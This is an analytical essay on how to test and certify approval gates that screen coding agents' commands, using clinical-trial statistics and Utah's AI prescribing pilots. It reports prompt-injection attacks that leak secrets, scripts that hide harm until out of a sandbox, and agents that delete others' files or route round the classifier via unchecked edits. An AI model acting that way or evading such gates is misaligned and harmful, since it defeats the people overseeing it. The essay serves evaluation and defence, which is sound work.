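Doctors know the approximate prevalence of the diseases they screen for. They can also find more real cases when they need them, as the IDx-DR researchers did by recruiting patients with high blood sugar. But nobody has a reliable figure for how often coding agents propose dangerous actions, and certifiers usually have to invent dangerous requests for their tests.

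Medicine's pass rules don't transfer directly either. A rule that allows up to 20% more misses than usual practice is meaningful when usual practice catches most cases. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and 20% more than that is over 100%, so a gate that blocked nothing would pass.

Many medical errors are also discovered later. A missed breast cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area was harmless. Macdonald and colleagues add that doctors have extensive data linking each grade of eye disease to later loss of sight, so they can estimate the harm from a miss without waiting years. But when an approval gate blocks a command, nobody finds out what the command would have done. If the gate misses a command that deletes a database, the error is obvious, but a stolen password may never be traced to the command that leaked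 it. Approval gates therefore depend more on expert labels, and mistakes in those labels are less likely to be corrected later.

Diseases also don't adapt to the software that looks for them, whereas someone planting instructions for an agent can study which commands a gate allows and try again. If each attempt had an 11% chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of ten succeeded. An attacker who learned from each failure could do better. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of requests can therefore be a fair estimate for honest mistakes but far too low for attacks.

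## Building the test cases and deciding which answers are correct

A gate's miss rate depends on which dangerous actions the evaluator chooses to test. Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Published | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | August 2026 | 7% |
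| 1,053 commands planted in paid testers' sessions | August 2026 | 11% |
| 52 real actions by agents at Anthropic | March 2026 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, only actions the classifier judged | April 2026 | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | April 2026 | 81.0% |

### What each test contains

Anthropic's synthetic leaks include sending sensitive data to an outside address and hiding passwords in web links, and many disguise what the command does. Anthropic warns against treating the strengthened gate's 7% miss rate in testing as its miss rate on real traffic. Apollo inserted its attacks into records of real coding sessions.

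Auto mode missed a much smaller share of the disguised leaks than of the 52 real actions, even though the leaks sound harder to catch. A likely reason is that sending secrets to an unknown server is wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for. Deleting a branch may be what the user wanted, so the classifier has to determine whether they agreed to it.

AmPermBench focuses on that second kind of decision. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, clean up old build files or delete branches, and deliberately left unclear which objects the agent should touch or how much damage a mistake could do. Their study came out within weeks of Anthropic's March figures, so changes to the gate probably explain little of the gap between 17% and 81%. False blocks were also more common in AmPermBench, at 31.9% of the permitted actions the classifier judged, compared with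 0.4% on Anthropic's ordinary traffic.

The agent made 253 changes during these tasks, but the classifier judged only 160 of them. The other 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without checking. Counting those as allowed raises the miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%, which implies that about 36% of the dangerous actions never reached the classifier. The gap was widest in tasks where agents cleaned up build files, with 92.9% of dangerous actions running. When the usual tool was unavailable, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. They might do this less often in a company where the tools are installed.

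The 52 real actions are the closest of these to ordinary work, but they include only dangers that someone noticed, so they leave out any dangerous command that an employee approved without anyone finding out. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its test of a model that reviews code. The test contained only problems that people had already found, so it couldn't show whether the model's new findings were correct. A set like this also can't fairly compare a gate with people, since employees automatically score perfectly on every action that was included because they refused it.

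### Past approvals as the answer key

OpenAI's results for Auto-review vary less, but they also depend on what the evaluators counted. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When they added attacks that deleted or altered data, the denial rate fell to 90.2%, about the same as the 90.3% rate for agents that overstepped their instructions.

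A fourth figure, 96.1%, comes from the MonitoringBench test, in which Auto-review got credit for a whole run if it would have rejected at least one action in it. This scoring is generous, because a gate that blocked 10% of actions at random would get credit for 88% of runs that were 20 actions long. A certifier should therefore check whether the gate blocked the harmful action.

To measure usability, Trębacz and colleagues ran Auto-review on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This measure treats every human approval as correct. Suppose people approved 1,000 requests and five of them were dangerous. A perfect gate would block those five and score 99.5%, while a gate that approved everything would score 100%. Some of the 0.9% that Auto-review denied may have been requests that the staff should not have approved.

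Most approved requests are probably safe, so the 99.1% figure is still good evidence that Auto-review rarely interrupts people unnecessarily. But experts would also have to judge the requests Auto-review denied to establish whether it is more careful than people are.

### Rules that nobody stated

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested three gates on AmPermBench's tasks and on tasks containing prompt injections. Every out-of-scope action, meaning one that affected something the task didn't allow the agent to change, came from the AmPermBench tasks.

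| Gate | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | +9 points |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | −3 points |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | −11 points |

The gates approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Two of the three blocked permitted actions more often than out-of-scope ones, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two block rates for every gate. The sample is too small to show whether any gate passes the no-skill check. Claude Code's gate, for example, might block out-of-scope actions 30 percentage points more often than permitted ones, or no more often. The table also can't be used to rank the products, because each gate judged its own agent's actions.

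Most of the misses occurred because the requests left out rules that the answer key applied. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the gate approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule like this, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The missing rules limited the task to a particular owner, part of the software, or environment.

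Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating the rule, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the login component. They resubmitted the same recorded actions without running them.

| Gate | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
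| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for all three gates, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found a similar effect while choosing a model for his company's approval tool. With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev caught 89.3% of the violations in a synthetic test and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. After Beno added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, Jev caught 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%.

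More information about the target didn't make up for a missing rule. When Yang and colleagues gave nine models the tool results as well as the request, but not the rule, misses went from 58% to 62%. With the rule stated, misses were 9% without the tool results and 2% with them. The tool results mattered most for cancelling jobs, because the command contains only a job number. With the rule stated, models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them.

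Some misses were clearly gate errors. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's gate rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of those 76. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was reversible or had limited effects. A clearer request wouldn't prevent these approvals, because the gate had already identified the lack of permission but gave more weight to the low risk.

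Stating the rules helped the agents even more than the gates. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. This is a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key. Real users would leave some rules out or get them wrong, and the study didn't test incomplete rules.

### Who knew what

When a request doesn't say whose files to delete, no reviewer could reliably match AmPermBench's answer key without knowing the rule behind it. The key expects a reviewer to block the agent from deleting other people's files but let it delete the user's own. One could argue that a careful reviewer should refuse such a vague request, and Anthropic instructs its classifier along these lines, telling it to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. But a gate that followed this strictly would also block the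 agent from deleting the user's own files, which the key counts as a false block.

The answer key therefore needs a third label for cases where the right response is to ask the user. Beno labels a case "unknown" when the evidence doesn't settle the answer and leaves it out of the error rates. For an approval gate, it would be better to keep these cases and report separately how often the gate asks the user, because a gate that guesses whenever a request is unclear can do a lot of damage.

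The same problem can distort a comparison with people. If the user who typed the request catches a deletion that the gate approves, it may be because the user knew a rule that nobody gave the gate. To compare the judgement of the user and the gate, a certifier should add a test in which both get the same request, rules and tool results. Comparing the results with those of the main test, where each has its usual information, would show whether the organisation needs a better gate or better instructions.

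Changing the wording of a request can show where the gate starts to fail. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, keeping the environment and the correct action the same. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. With approvals switched off, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which agents acted affected the wrong target or went too far. Vague targets did far more harm than vague descriptions of the risk. A certifier could give a gate the same sets of requests and report separate miss rates for clear and unclear ones.

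### Safe twins

Ordinary traffic is often too easy a test for false blocks, since few gates will block a command that lists files. Safe twins, which are harmless cases that look the same as dangerous ones, are a harder test. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs, each with a dangerous case and its safe twin. In each pair, the user makes the same request and the agent issues the same command, such as running a deployment script. The script only deploys the project in the safe twin, but in the dangerous case it also deletes or overwrites a file that the request didn't mention.

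The researchers used the pairs to test their own gate, Caper. It takes a snapshot of a sandbox, runs the command in the sandbox with the network off, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. Caper then keeps the result or restores the snapshot.

| Gate | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked |
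|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a general safety classifier | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Auto mode blocked four commands in each group. It couldn't do better than chance, because the two versions differ only in the script's code, which its classifier doesn't see. The researchers also replaced its classifier model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result doesn't measure the product that Anthropic sells. They didn't test people, but someone who sees only the command in a prompt would have the same difficulty.

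The twins also prevented a wrong conclusion about Caper's design. In one variation, Caper didn't run the command first, and a model predicted its effects by reading the files instead. This variation blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. An evaluator with only dangerous cases would still have preferred it, because only 3.9% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for the normal version.

Caper has limits that these pairs don't test. It can't undo anything that happens outside the sandbox, and a malicious script could avoid doing harm until it detects that it is running outside a sandbox. The pairs also suit Caper well, because the harm is always in code whose effects it can observe. Pairs like these mainly test whether a gate can detect what a command does, so a certifier who used only them would learn little about whether it can correctly interpret what the user allowed.

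Pairs of cases with the same operation but different permissions can test whether a gate recognizes when an operation is allowed. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed each of 50 operations in two situations where it was allowed and two where it wasn't. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has authority to issue it and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. A gate that always allows or always blocks gets half of these cases wrong.

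Their results also show why a certifier should count failed reviews separately. One small model let through none of 80 forbidden operations, but it chose to block only 22 of them. Its replies to the other 58 were unreadable, so the system blocked those operations by default. The model allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the researchers forced it to reply in a valid format, it still let through no forbidden operations and allowed 71 of the permitted ones.

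### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a carefully built answer key can contain mistakes. Wu and colleagues also tested Caper on SABER, a set of coding tasks, and found that its automatic scoring sometimes reported harm where there was none. For example, it counted checking a script for typing errors as running the script. Correcting these mistakes lowered the measured share of tasks that ended in harm from 16.0% to 14.8% with auto mode and from 9.0% to 6.7% with Caper. The researchers scored every system with the corrected key and published both sets of results. Caper did best in both. But the corrections helped Caper more than auto mode, so it would have been better for someone without a product in the test to make them.

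Where possible, the reference answer should come from running the action in a safe copy of the system. Wu and colleagues ran every script in their pairs and confirmed that the dangerous version damaged the file and its twin didn't. Running an action shows what it does, but people still have to decide whether the user allowed it. Three security specialists labelled Jing and colleagues' 200 situations and agreed on 186. They discussed the other 14, and in three of those the final label went against the original majority.

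People and models find it harder to agree on which actions are harmful. For *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), Claude labelled 128 scenarios twice. The two rounds agreed on what the user had authorised in every scenario, but on which actions were harmful in only 104. A third round settled the disagreements, and a person who wasn't an author confirmed the results. Repeated answers from one model are weak evidence that a label is right, because the model can make the same mistake each time. Beno had GPT-6 write the labels and Claude Opus 5.5 relabel every case without seeing GPT-6's answers. This is safer, although both models can still make the same mistake.

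### Putting the test set together

The test set should include both real and synthetic cases. Real cases show which dangers come up in ordinary work, but synthetic ones are needed for safe twins and for dangers too rare to collect. The certifier should report results for the two separately. If Anthropic had combined its 52 real actions with its 1,000 synthetic leaks, the overall miss rate would have been about 6%, which would have hidden the 17% miss rate on the real actions.

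Experts should label each case's severity before the gate reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed the prompt injections it missed mostly because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They may well be right, but an evaluator who judges severity after seeing the misses can explain away almost any of them. The 0-to-10 scale that Anthropic used for real sessions would work for these labels.

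The certifier should hide some of the cases from the gate's developer. Apollo withheld one set of attacks from Anthropic and used it to test the strengthened gate. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The certifier should hold back whole scenarios, because a gate tuned on one version of a branch-deletion task will do better on the next version. Beno held back whole scenarios, then wrote 16 new ones after the first tests. Jev caught 95.6% of the violations in the new scenarios, down from 98.2%.

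Test cases should reach the gate as they would in real use. *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode allowed every test action when the researchers put the instruction to perform it in the user's message, presumably because the user then seemed to have asked for it, so they had to put it in the agent's background instructions instead. Length also matters, since most models caught far fewer violations when Beno cut off actions longer than 16 kilobytes, although he had only 20 such actions to test.

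The certifier should run each case several times. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Code's gate judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three rounds and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The request was the same each time, so a certifier who ran the test once could have reported a miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%.

A dangerous action that bypasses the gate should count as allowed, because it harms the organisation whether or not the classifier checked it. The classifier's miss rate on the actions it does check is still useful to its developer. Counting bypassed actions matters particularly when the gate is compared with people. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file, so a person can refuse edits that auto mode lets through unchecked. Leaving those edits out of the test would hide a protection that users lose when the gate replaces manual approval.

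## Setting the margin and the number of test cases

Once the test cases have reference answers, the certifier has to decide what result counts as a pass and how many cases the test needs. Both decisions depend on how uncertain the measured rates are. A gate that misses 5 of 100 dangerous requests could have a true miss rate of 10%. The pass rule should therefore apply to the worst rate that is plausible given the result, rather than to the measured rate.

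### Three pass rules

Let d be the gate's miss rate minus people's miss rate, so a positive d means that the gate is worse.

| Pass rule | The gate passes if | Baseline it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | upper limit of d < 0 | Typical approver |
| Non-inferiority | upper limit of d < margin | Attentive expert |
| Confidence bound | upper limit of the gate's miss rate < highest miss rate allowed | Fixed floor |

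In the first two rules, the upper limit is the top of the 95% confidence interval, roughly d plus 1.96 standard errors. A gate exactly as good as the people would pass the superiority rule by luck 2.5% of the time. For floors, the examples below use a slightly looser limit, so a gate exactly at the floor would pass 5% of the time.

Suppose a gate misses 12% of dangerous requests, experts miss 10%, and the confidence interval for the difference, d, runs from −1 to 5 points. The gate fails the superiority rule. It passes the non-inferiority rule with a margin of 6 points but not with a margin of 3.

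The gate should have to beat typical approvers, since nearly matching them may prove nothing. A gate that does slightly worse than experts can be worth accepting, because experts catch most dangers and the gate frees their time.

### Justifying the margin by harm

A margin is a number of extra misses that someone has agreed to accept:

margin = extra misses tolerated per year / dangerous requests per year

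If experts now review 400 dangerous requests a year and the company would accept at most 8 more misses, the margin is 2 percentage points.

Drug regulators often base the margin on how well the existing treatment works. The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a heart attack drug that researchers compared with an older one, streptokinase. In earlier trials, streptokinase reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1 points. The regulator wanted reteplase to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points.

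Keeping half the benefit would be a bad rule for a gate that replaces experts. If the experts catch 95% of dangerous requests, a gate that keeps half of that benefit catches only 47.5%. The European Medicines Agency likewise warns in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) that a large benefit from the existing drug doesn't make a large loss acceptable.

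Convenience also influences margins, because a narrow one needs a much larger test. If the gate is truly as good as the experts, the number of dangerous cases that gives it an 80% chance of passing is roughly:

cases = 7.84 × share of cases on which gate and experts disagree / margin²

With disagreement on 15% of cases, a 5-point margin needs about 470 cases and a 2-point margin about 2,900. A certifier who can test only 470 will be tempted to choose 5 points, but in the example above that margin would allow 20 extra misses a year instead of 8. The FDA admits that it commonly accepts the loss of half the benefit partly because stricter margins would make trials impractically large. The EMA advises researchers in this position to acknowledge that they can't show what they wanted to, rather than pick a margin they can achieve.

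The two regulators also differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with, say, fewer serious side effects. EMA doesn't accept advantages that researchers only expect when planning the trial, and would have them test those separately. EMA's approach is safer for a gate, since a vendor will always expect the gate to save time. The certifier can measure the time saved and then decide openly whether it is worth the extra misses.

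Published trials are a poor source of margins to copy because many don't justify the margin they use. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a justification in only 62 of 114 trials. Another review, *Non-Inferiority Trials*, found a justification in about half of the articles it covered.

A carelessly run test also makes non-inferiority easier to show, because many mistakes make the two groups look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same could happen in a gate test if some people in the manual-approval group had auto mode on.

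### How standards slip

Suppose a gate misses 10% of dangerous requests, and the certifier allows each new version to be up to 3 percentage points worse than the last. If every version is 2 points worse, five updates raise the miss rate to 20%, even though each version can pass a large enough test. If the certifier compared every version with the first one instead, the third would fail, with a miss rate of 14%.

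Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* describes the danger for migraine drugs, where drug B nearly matches drug A, and drug C nearly matches drug B. The paper recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials against placebo.

Bio-creep can happen even if each new version has to improve on some measure. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer whose updates each lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one fell. With a margin of 5 points, each update was acceptable compared with the version before it. The table applies the same pattern to a gate.

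| Version | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 3.75% |
| 3 | 11.25% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 17 | 20% | 15% |

Comparing each version only with the first doesn't fully solve the problem, because the software can lose later improvements and still pass. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the software first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better, and this policy worked about as badly as approving everything. They therefore recommend comparing each update with every version approved before it.

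They also limit the errors that build up over many tests. If a vendor submits 20 versions that are each just bad enough to deserve rejection, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

### What 9 misses in 52 can support

Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real dangerous actions corresponds to 9 misses out of 52. The company didn't publish the count, and the 6.6% it gave for the fast filter isn't a whole number out of 52, so it may have averaged repeated runs. Assuming 9 misses, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 8.2% to 30.3%. (Wilson's method, a common approximation, gives 9.4% to 29.7%.)

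| Claim about the March gate | Do 9 misses in 52 support it? |
|---|---|
| It misses less than a third of such actions | Yes |
| It misses less than 20% | No, because 30% is plausible |
| It misses more than 10% | No, because 8% is plausible |
| It is worse than a careful reader who misses 10% | No, for the same reason |
| It is worse than the August gate, which missed 11% of the testers' commands | No, because chance could explain the gap, and the actions were different |

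A certifier with a 10% limit couldn't pass this gate, but couldn't show that the gate exceeds the limit either, so the right response is to collect more cases. The interval also accounts only for chance in which actions ended up in the set, not for dangers that nobody noticed.

### No successes in 720 attempts

In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks on Claude Code with auto mode succeeded. The usual standard error formula gives zero here, as if the true success rate were known exactly. A better method is to find the highest success rate that could plausibly have produced no successes.

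If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

upper limit = 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 720 attempts, the upper limit is about 0.4%.

However, the attempts weren't independent, because the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Suppose that 4% of all possible scenarios always defeat the gate and the other 96% never do. The chance that 72 randomly chosen scenarios include none of the dangerous ones is 0.96⁷², or about 5%. Running each scenario more times wouldn't change that. If the scenario is the proper unit, the rule of three gives 3/72, or about 4%, ten times the first figure.

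The truth probably lies between the two, depending on how strongly the results of repeated runs agree. If r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the number of independent attempts that the test is worth is roughly:

effective attempts = 720 / (1 + 9r)

A correlation of 0.5 gives about 131 effective attempts and an upper limit of 2.3%. A test with no successes can't show what the correlation is. The results for OpenAI's Codex could help estimate it, since 5.83% of 720 attempts is 42 successful attacks, but Anthropic didn't publish how many scenarios those 42 came from. If they came from only five or six scenarios, repeated runs add very little information.

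In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide written at Anthropic, Miller (2024) warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. Miller found a similar problem with groups of related questions. On a reading test with 588 such groups, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping.

Repeated runs are still useful if the gate's decisions on the same case vary between runs. In one of Miller's examples, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score. More runs can remove at most two-thirds of the single-run variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

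The attackers had also optimised these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the models tested. The 4% limit therefore applies to attacks prepared for a different target. An attacker who could practise on the current product might do better.

### How many dangerous cases a test needs

The same reasoning determines how many cases a test against a fixed floor needs. The table lists the number of independent dangerous cases a certifier needs to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below a given limit.

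| Misses in the test | Cases needed to show below 5% | Cases needed to show below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

Drug regulators prefer a stricter limit, a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass, which would raise the required test cases from 59 to 72 and from 299 to 368.

The smallest test needs only 59 cases but will fail many good gates. A gate that truly misses 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through it without a miss, which is required to pass. With 234 cases and up to 6 misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 81%, while a gate that misses 5% still has only a 5% chance.

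The certifier must fix the number of cases and the number of allowed misses before the test. Extending a planned 59-case test to 93 cases after seeing one miss gives the gate a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of certifying a bad one.

Each severity class with its own limit needs its own test cases. To show that a gate misses less than 0.2% of severe requests, a certifier would need to test it on about 1,500 different severe cases with no misses. Few organisations could write that many realistic cases, which is another reason not to give the agent access to severe actions.

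### Judging the same requests

A comparison between people and the gate is more precise if both judge the same requests. Some requests are harder than others, so with different sets, one side could get easier requests by luck. In this invented example, both judged the same 200 dangerous requests.

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Person allowed | 24 | 16 | 40 |
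| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The gate caught 87% and people caught 80%. If they had judged separate sets of 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the gate's lead would run from slightly below zero to 14 points, and the gate would fail the superiority rule. Because both judged the same requests, the interval is 1.4 to 12.6 points, and the gate passes.

McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the two sides disagreed. The 166 requests that both blocked or both allowed don't favour either. If the gate and people were equally good, the other 34 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With b requests that only the gate blocked and c that only the person blocked, the test statistic is:

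(b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 10)² / 34 = 5.8

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as Yang and colleagues did when they compared gates' decisions on the same recorded actions. Here the exact probability of a split at least this uneven is 2.4%.

Miller calls the extra precision from such pairing "free" because it requires no additional questions. The gain depends on the same cases tending to be hard for both sides. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can estimate how many cases a test needs for a chosen degree of this overlap.

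### Differences between people

The calculation above treats "the person" as a single approver. If one expert judged all 200 requests, the result would apply only to that expert, and another expert might have missed half as many.

Radiologists deal with this through multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several readers all judge the same set of images. The ten British breast-screening readers who each read 60 mammograms with and without AI are an example. The analysis treats both the readers and the images as samples from larger groups. The uncertainty in people's average miss rate then has three parts:

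variance = (variation between people / number of people) + (variation between cases / number of cases) + (remaining variation / number of judgements)

Adding test cases doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between experts. Suppose experts' true miss rates typically differ from their average by 6 points. With five experts, the average has a standard error of at least 2.7 points, even if each expert judges 10,000 requests. With 20 experts, that minimum falls to 1.3 points. A certifier who wants to use a 2-point margin therefore needs many experts as well as many requests.

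*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that estimates how much each group of related questions shifts the score. A certifier can use the same kind of model, with one shift for each person and one for each request.

Typical approvers should see only one or two dangerous requests each. In Anthropic's tester study, each of the 1,053 answers came from a different person, so the result already reflects differences between people. But Anthropic didn't publish how many different commands it used. If all 1,053 were different, the gate's 89% catch rate is accurate to within about 2 points. If there were only 30, and the gate always gave the same verdict on the same command, the rate is accurate only to within about 11 points.

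Paired tests also don't fully capture changes in the gate's own decisions from run to run, as Yang and colleagues caution.

### A worked certification plan

Suppose a company's coding agents propose about 50 serious requests a month, such as deleting colleagues' work that would take days to rebuild. The company can tolerate five misses a month, which gives a limit of 10%. An expert reviews anything more severe. Before testing, the security team writes down this plan.

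1. The certificate will cover one version of the gate, with the company's own settings, for honest mistakes by agents. It won't cover attacks.
2. An outside evaluator writes 300 dangerous requests, each from a different scenario, and a safe twin for each. Experts also confirm that 1,000 ordinary requests are safe.
3. Each of 300 engineers sees one of the dangerous requests at a random point in a normal working day. The gate judges the same 300.
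4. The gate must beat the engineers: the upper limit of d must be below zero.
5. The upper limit of the gate's miss rate must be below 10%, which allows at most 21 misses in 300.
6. The upper limit of its false-block rate on ordinary requests must be below 2%, which allows at most 12 in 1,000. It must also block dangerous requests clearly more often than their safe twins.
7. The gate must meet every rule, and the security team makes the decision, not the vendor.

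The seventh item controls the error rate. If the vendor could pass by meeting any one of several rules, each rule would give it another chance to pass by luck. Requiring all of them avoids this but makes a good gate more likely to fail. A gate that truly misses 5% has about a 95% chance of meeting the fifth rule, while one that misses 7% has only about a 56% chance.

The gate gets these results:

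| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the engineers | Gate misses 36 (12%), engineers miss 240 (80%); d is −68 points (95% confidence interval −74 to −62) | Pass |
| Miss rate below 10% | Upper limit about 16% | Fail |
| False-block rate below 2% | 6 of 1,000 blocked | Pass |
| Tell dangerous requests from safe twins | 88% of dangerous requests and 9% of twins blocked | Pass |

The gate doesn't get the certificate, even though it is far better than the engineers it would replace. Out of 50 dangerous requests a month, it would let about 6 through, one more than the company can tolerate, while the engineers let about 40 through. A temporary certificate makes sense in this situation, provided the plan allowed for one before anyone saw the results.

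Conversely, a gate can meet the floor but fail the comparison if the human team reviews carefully. Suppose the vendor improves the gate until it misses 15 of the 300 requests, or 5%, which meets the floor. All ten reviewers on the company's payments team judge the same 300 requests, with as much time as they need, and miss 2% on average. The team handles 100 such requests a year and would accept one extra miss, so its margin is 1 point. Allowing for variation among reviewers and among requests, the confidence interval for d is 0.2 to 5.8 points. The gate fails the comparison because the interval extends above the margin.

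A test of this size could have shown that a gate was good enough for the payments team only if the gate beat the reviewers. Even if a gate as good as the reviewers disagreed with them on only 3% of requests, the test would need about 2,350 cases for a 1-point margin, according to the earlier formula. If the company can't produce that many, it should say so and keep its reviewers rather than widen the margin to 5 points.

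## Releasing the gate in stages and measuring again

A gate that passes its tests has judged only the requests an evaluator chose. Releasing it in stages lets a certifier compare it with people on live requests while a person can still stop its mistakes. Utah is trying this with AI systems that prescribe medicines, under a programme that temporarily waives some state rules.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

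In October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health began issuing first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

The second stage is riskier than the first because a patient may start treatment before anyone notices a mistake. That may be tolerable for an acne cream, but it is too late to review a command after it has deleted a database. A coding agent's gate should therefore move to later stages one class of action at a time, starting with actions that people can undo.

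An earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers prescription renewals. Its stages are larger. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals after it does. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

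In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend this pilot. The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the AI must show "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second begins. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark, so officials could decide what counts as safe after seeing the results.

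The early stages are also too small to measure how often the AI misses rare dangers. If 2% of renewal requests are dangerous, the first 250 patients would include about five dangerous requests, and an AI that caught all five could still have a true miss rate of 45%. The first 100 acne patients would include about two. Supervised release is good at exposing frequent faults, such as misread pill bottles, but it can't replace a test that includes many requests known to be dangerous.

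Utah also had to decide how demanding its human baseline should be. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic's AI should need access to a patient's full health record, and reasoned that this would hold it to a standard ordinary renewals don't meet. The same reasoning supports using the typical approver as the baseline. Still, the state's list of improvements to the pilot includes stronger health-record requirements.

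### What 91% agreement means

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the rest were overly cautious.

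Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages give the following table.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

If the physicians' answers are correct, the AI missed 65 (25%) of the 258 requests that needed a closer look and needlessly escalated 12% of the others. These errors are hard to see in an agreement rate of 91% because most requests are easy.

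A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually thought renewal was fine. Both physicians had doubts about only 3% of the recommended renewals. Counting only those cases as misses lowers the miss rate to about 10%. But the second physician apparently didn't review renewals that the first had approved, so this procedure could only lower the number of misses.

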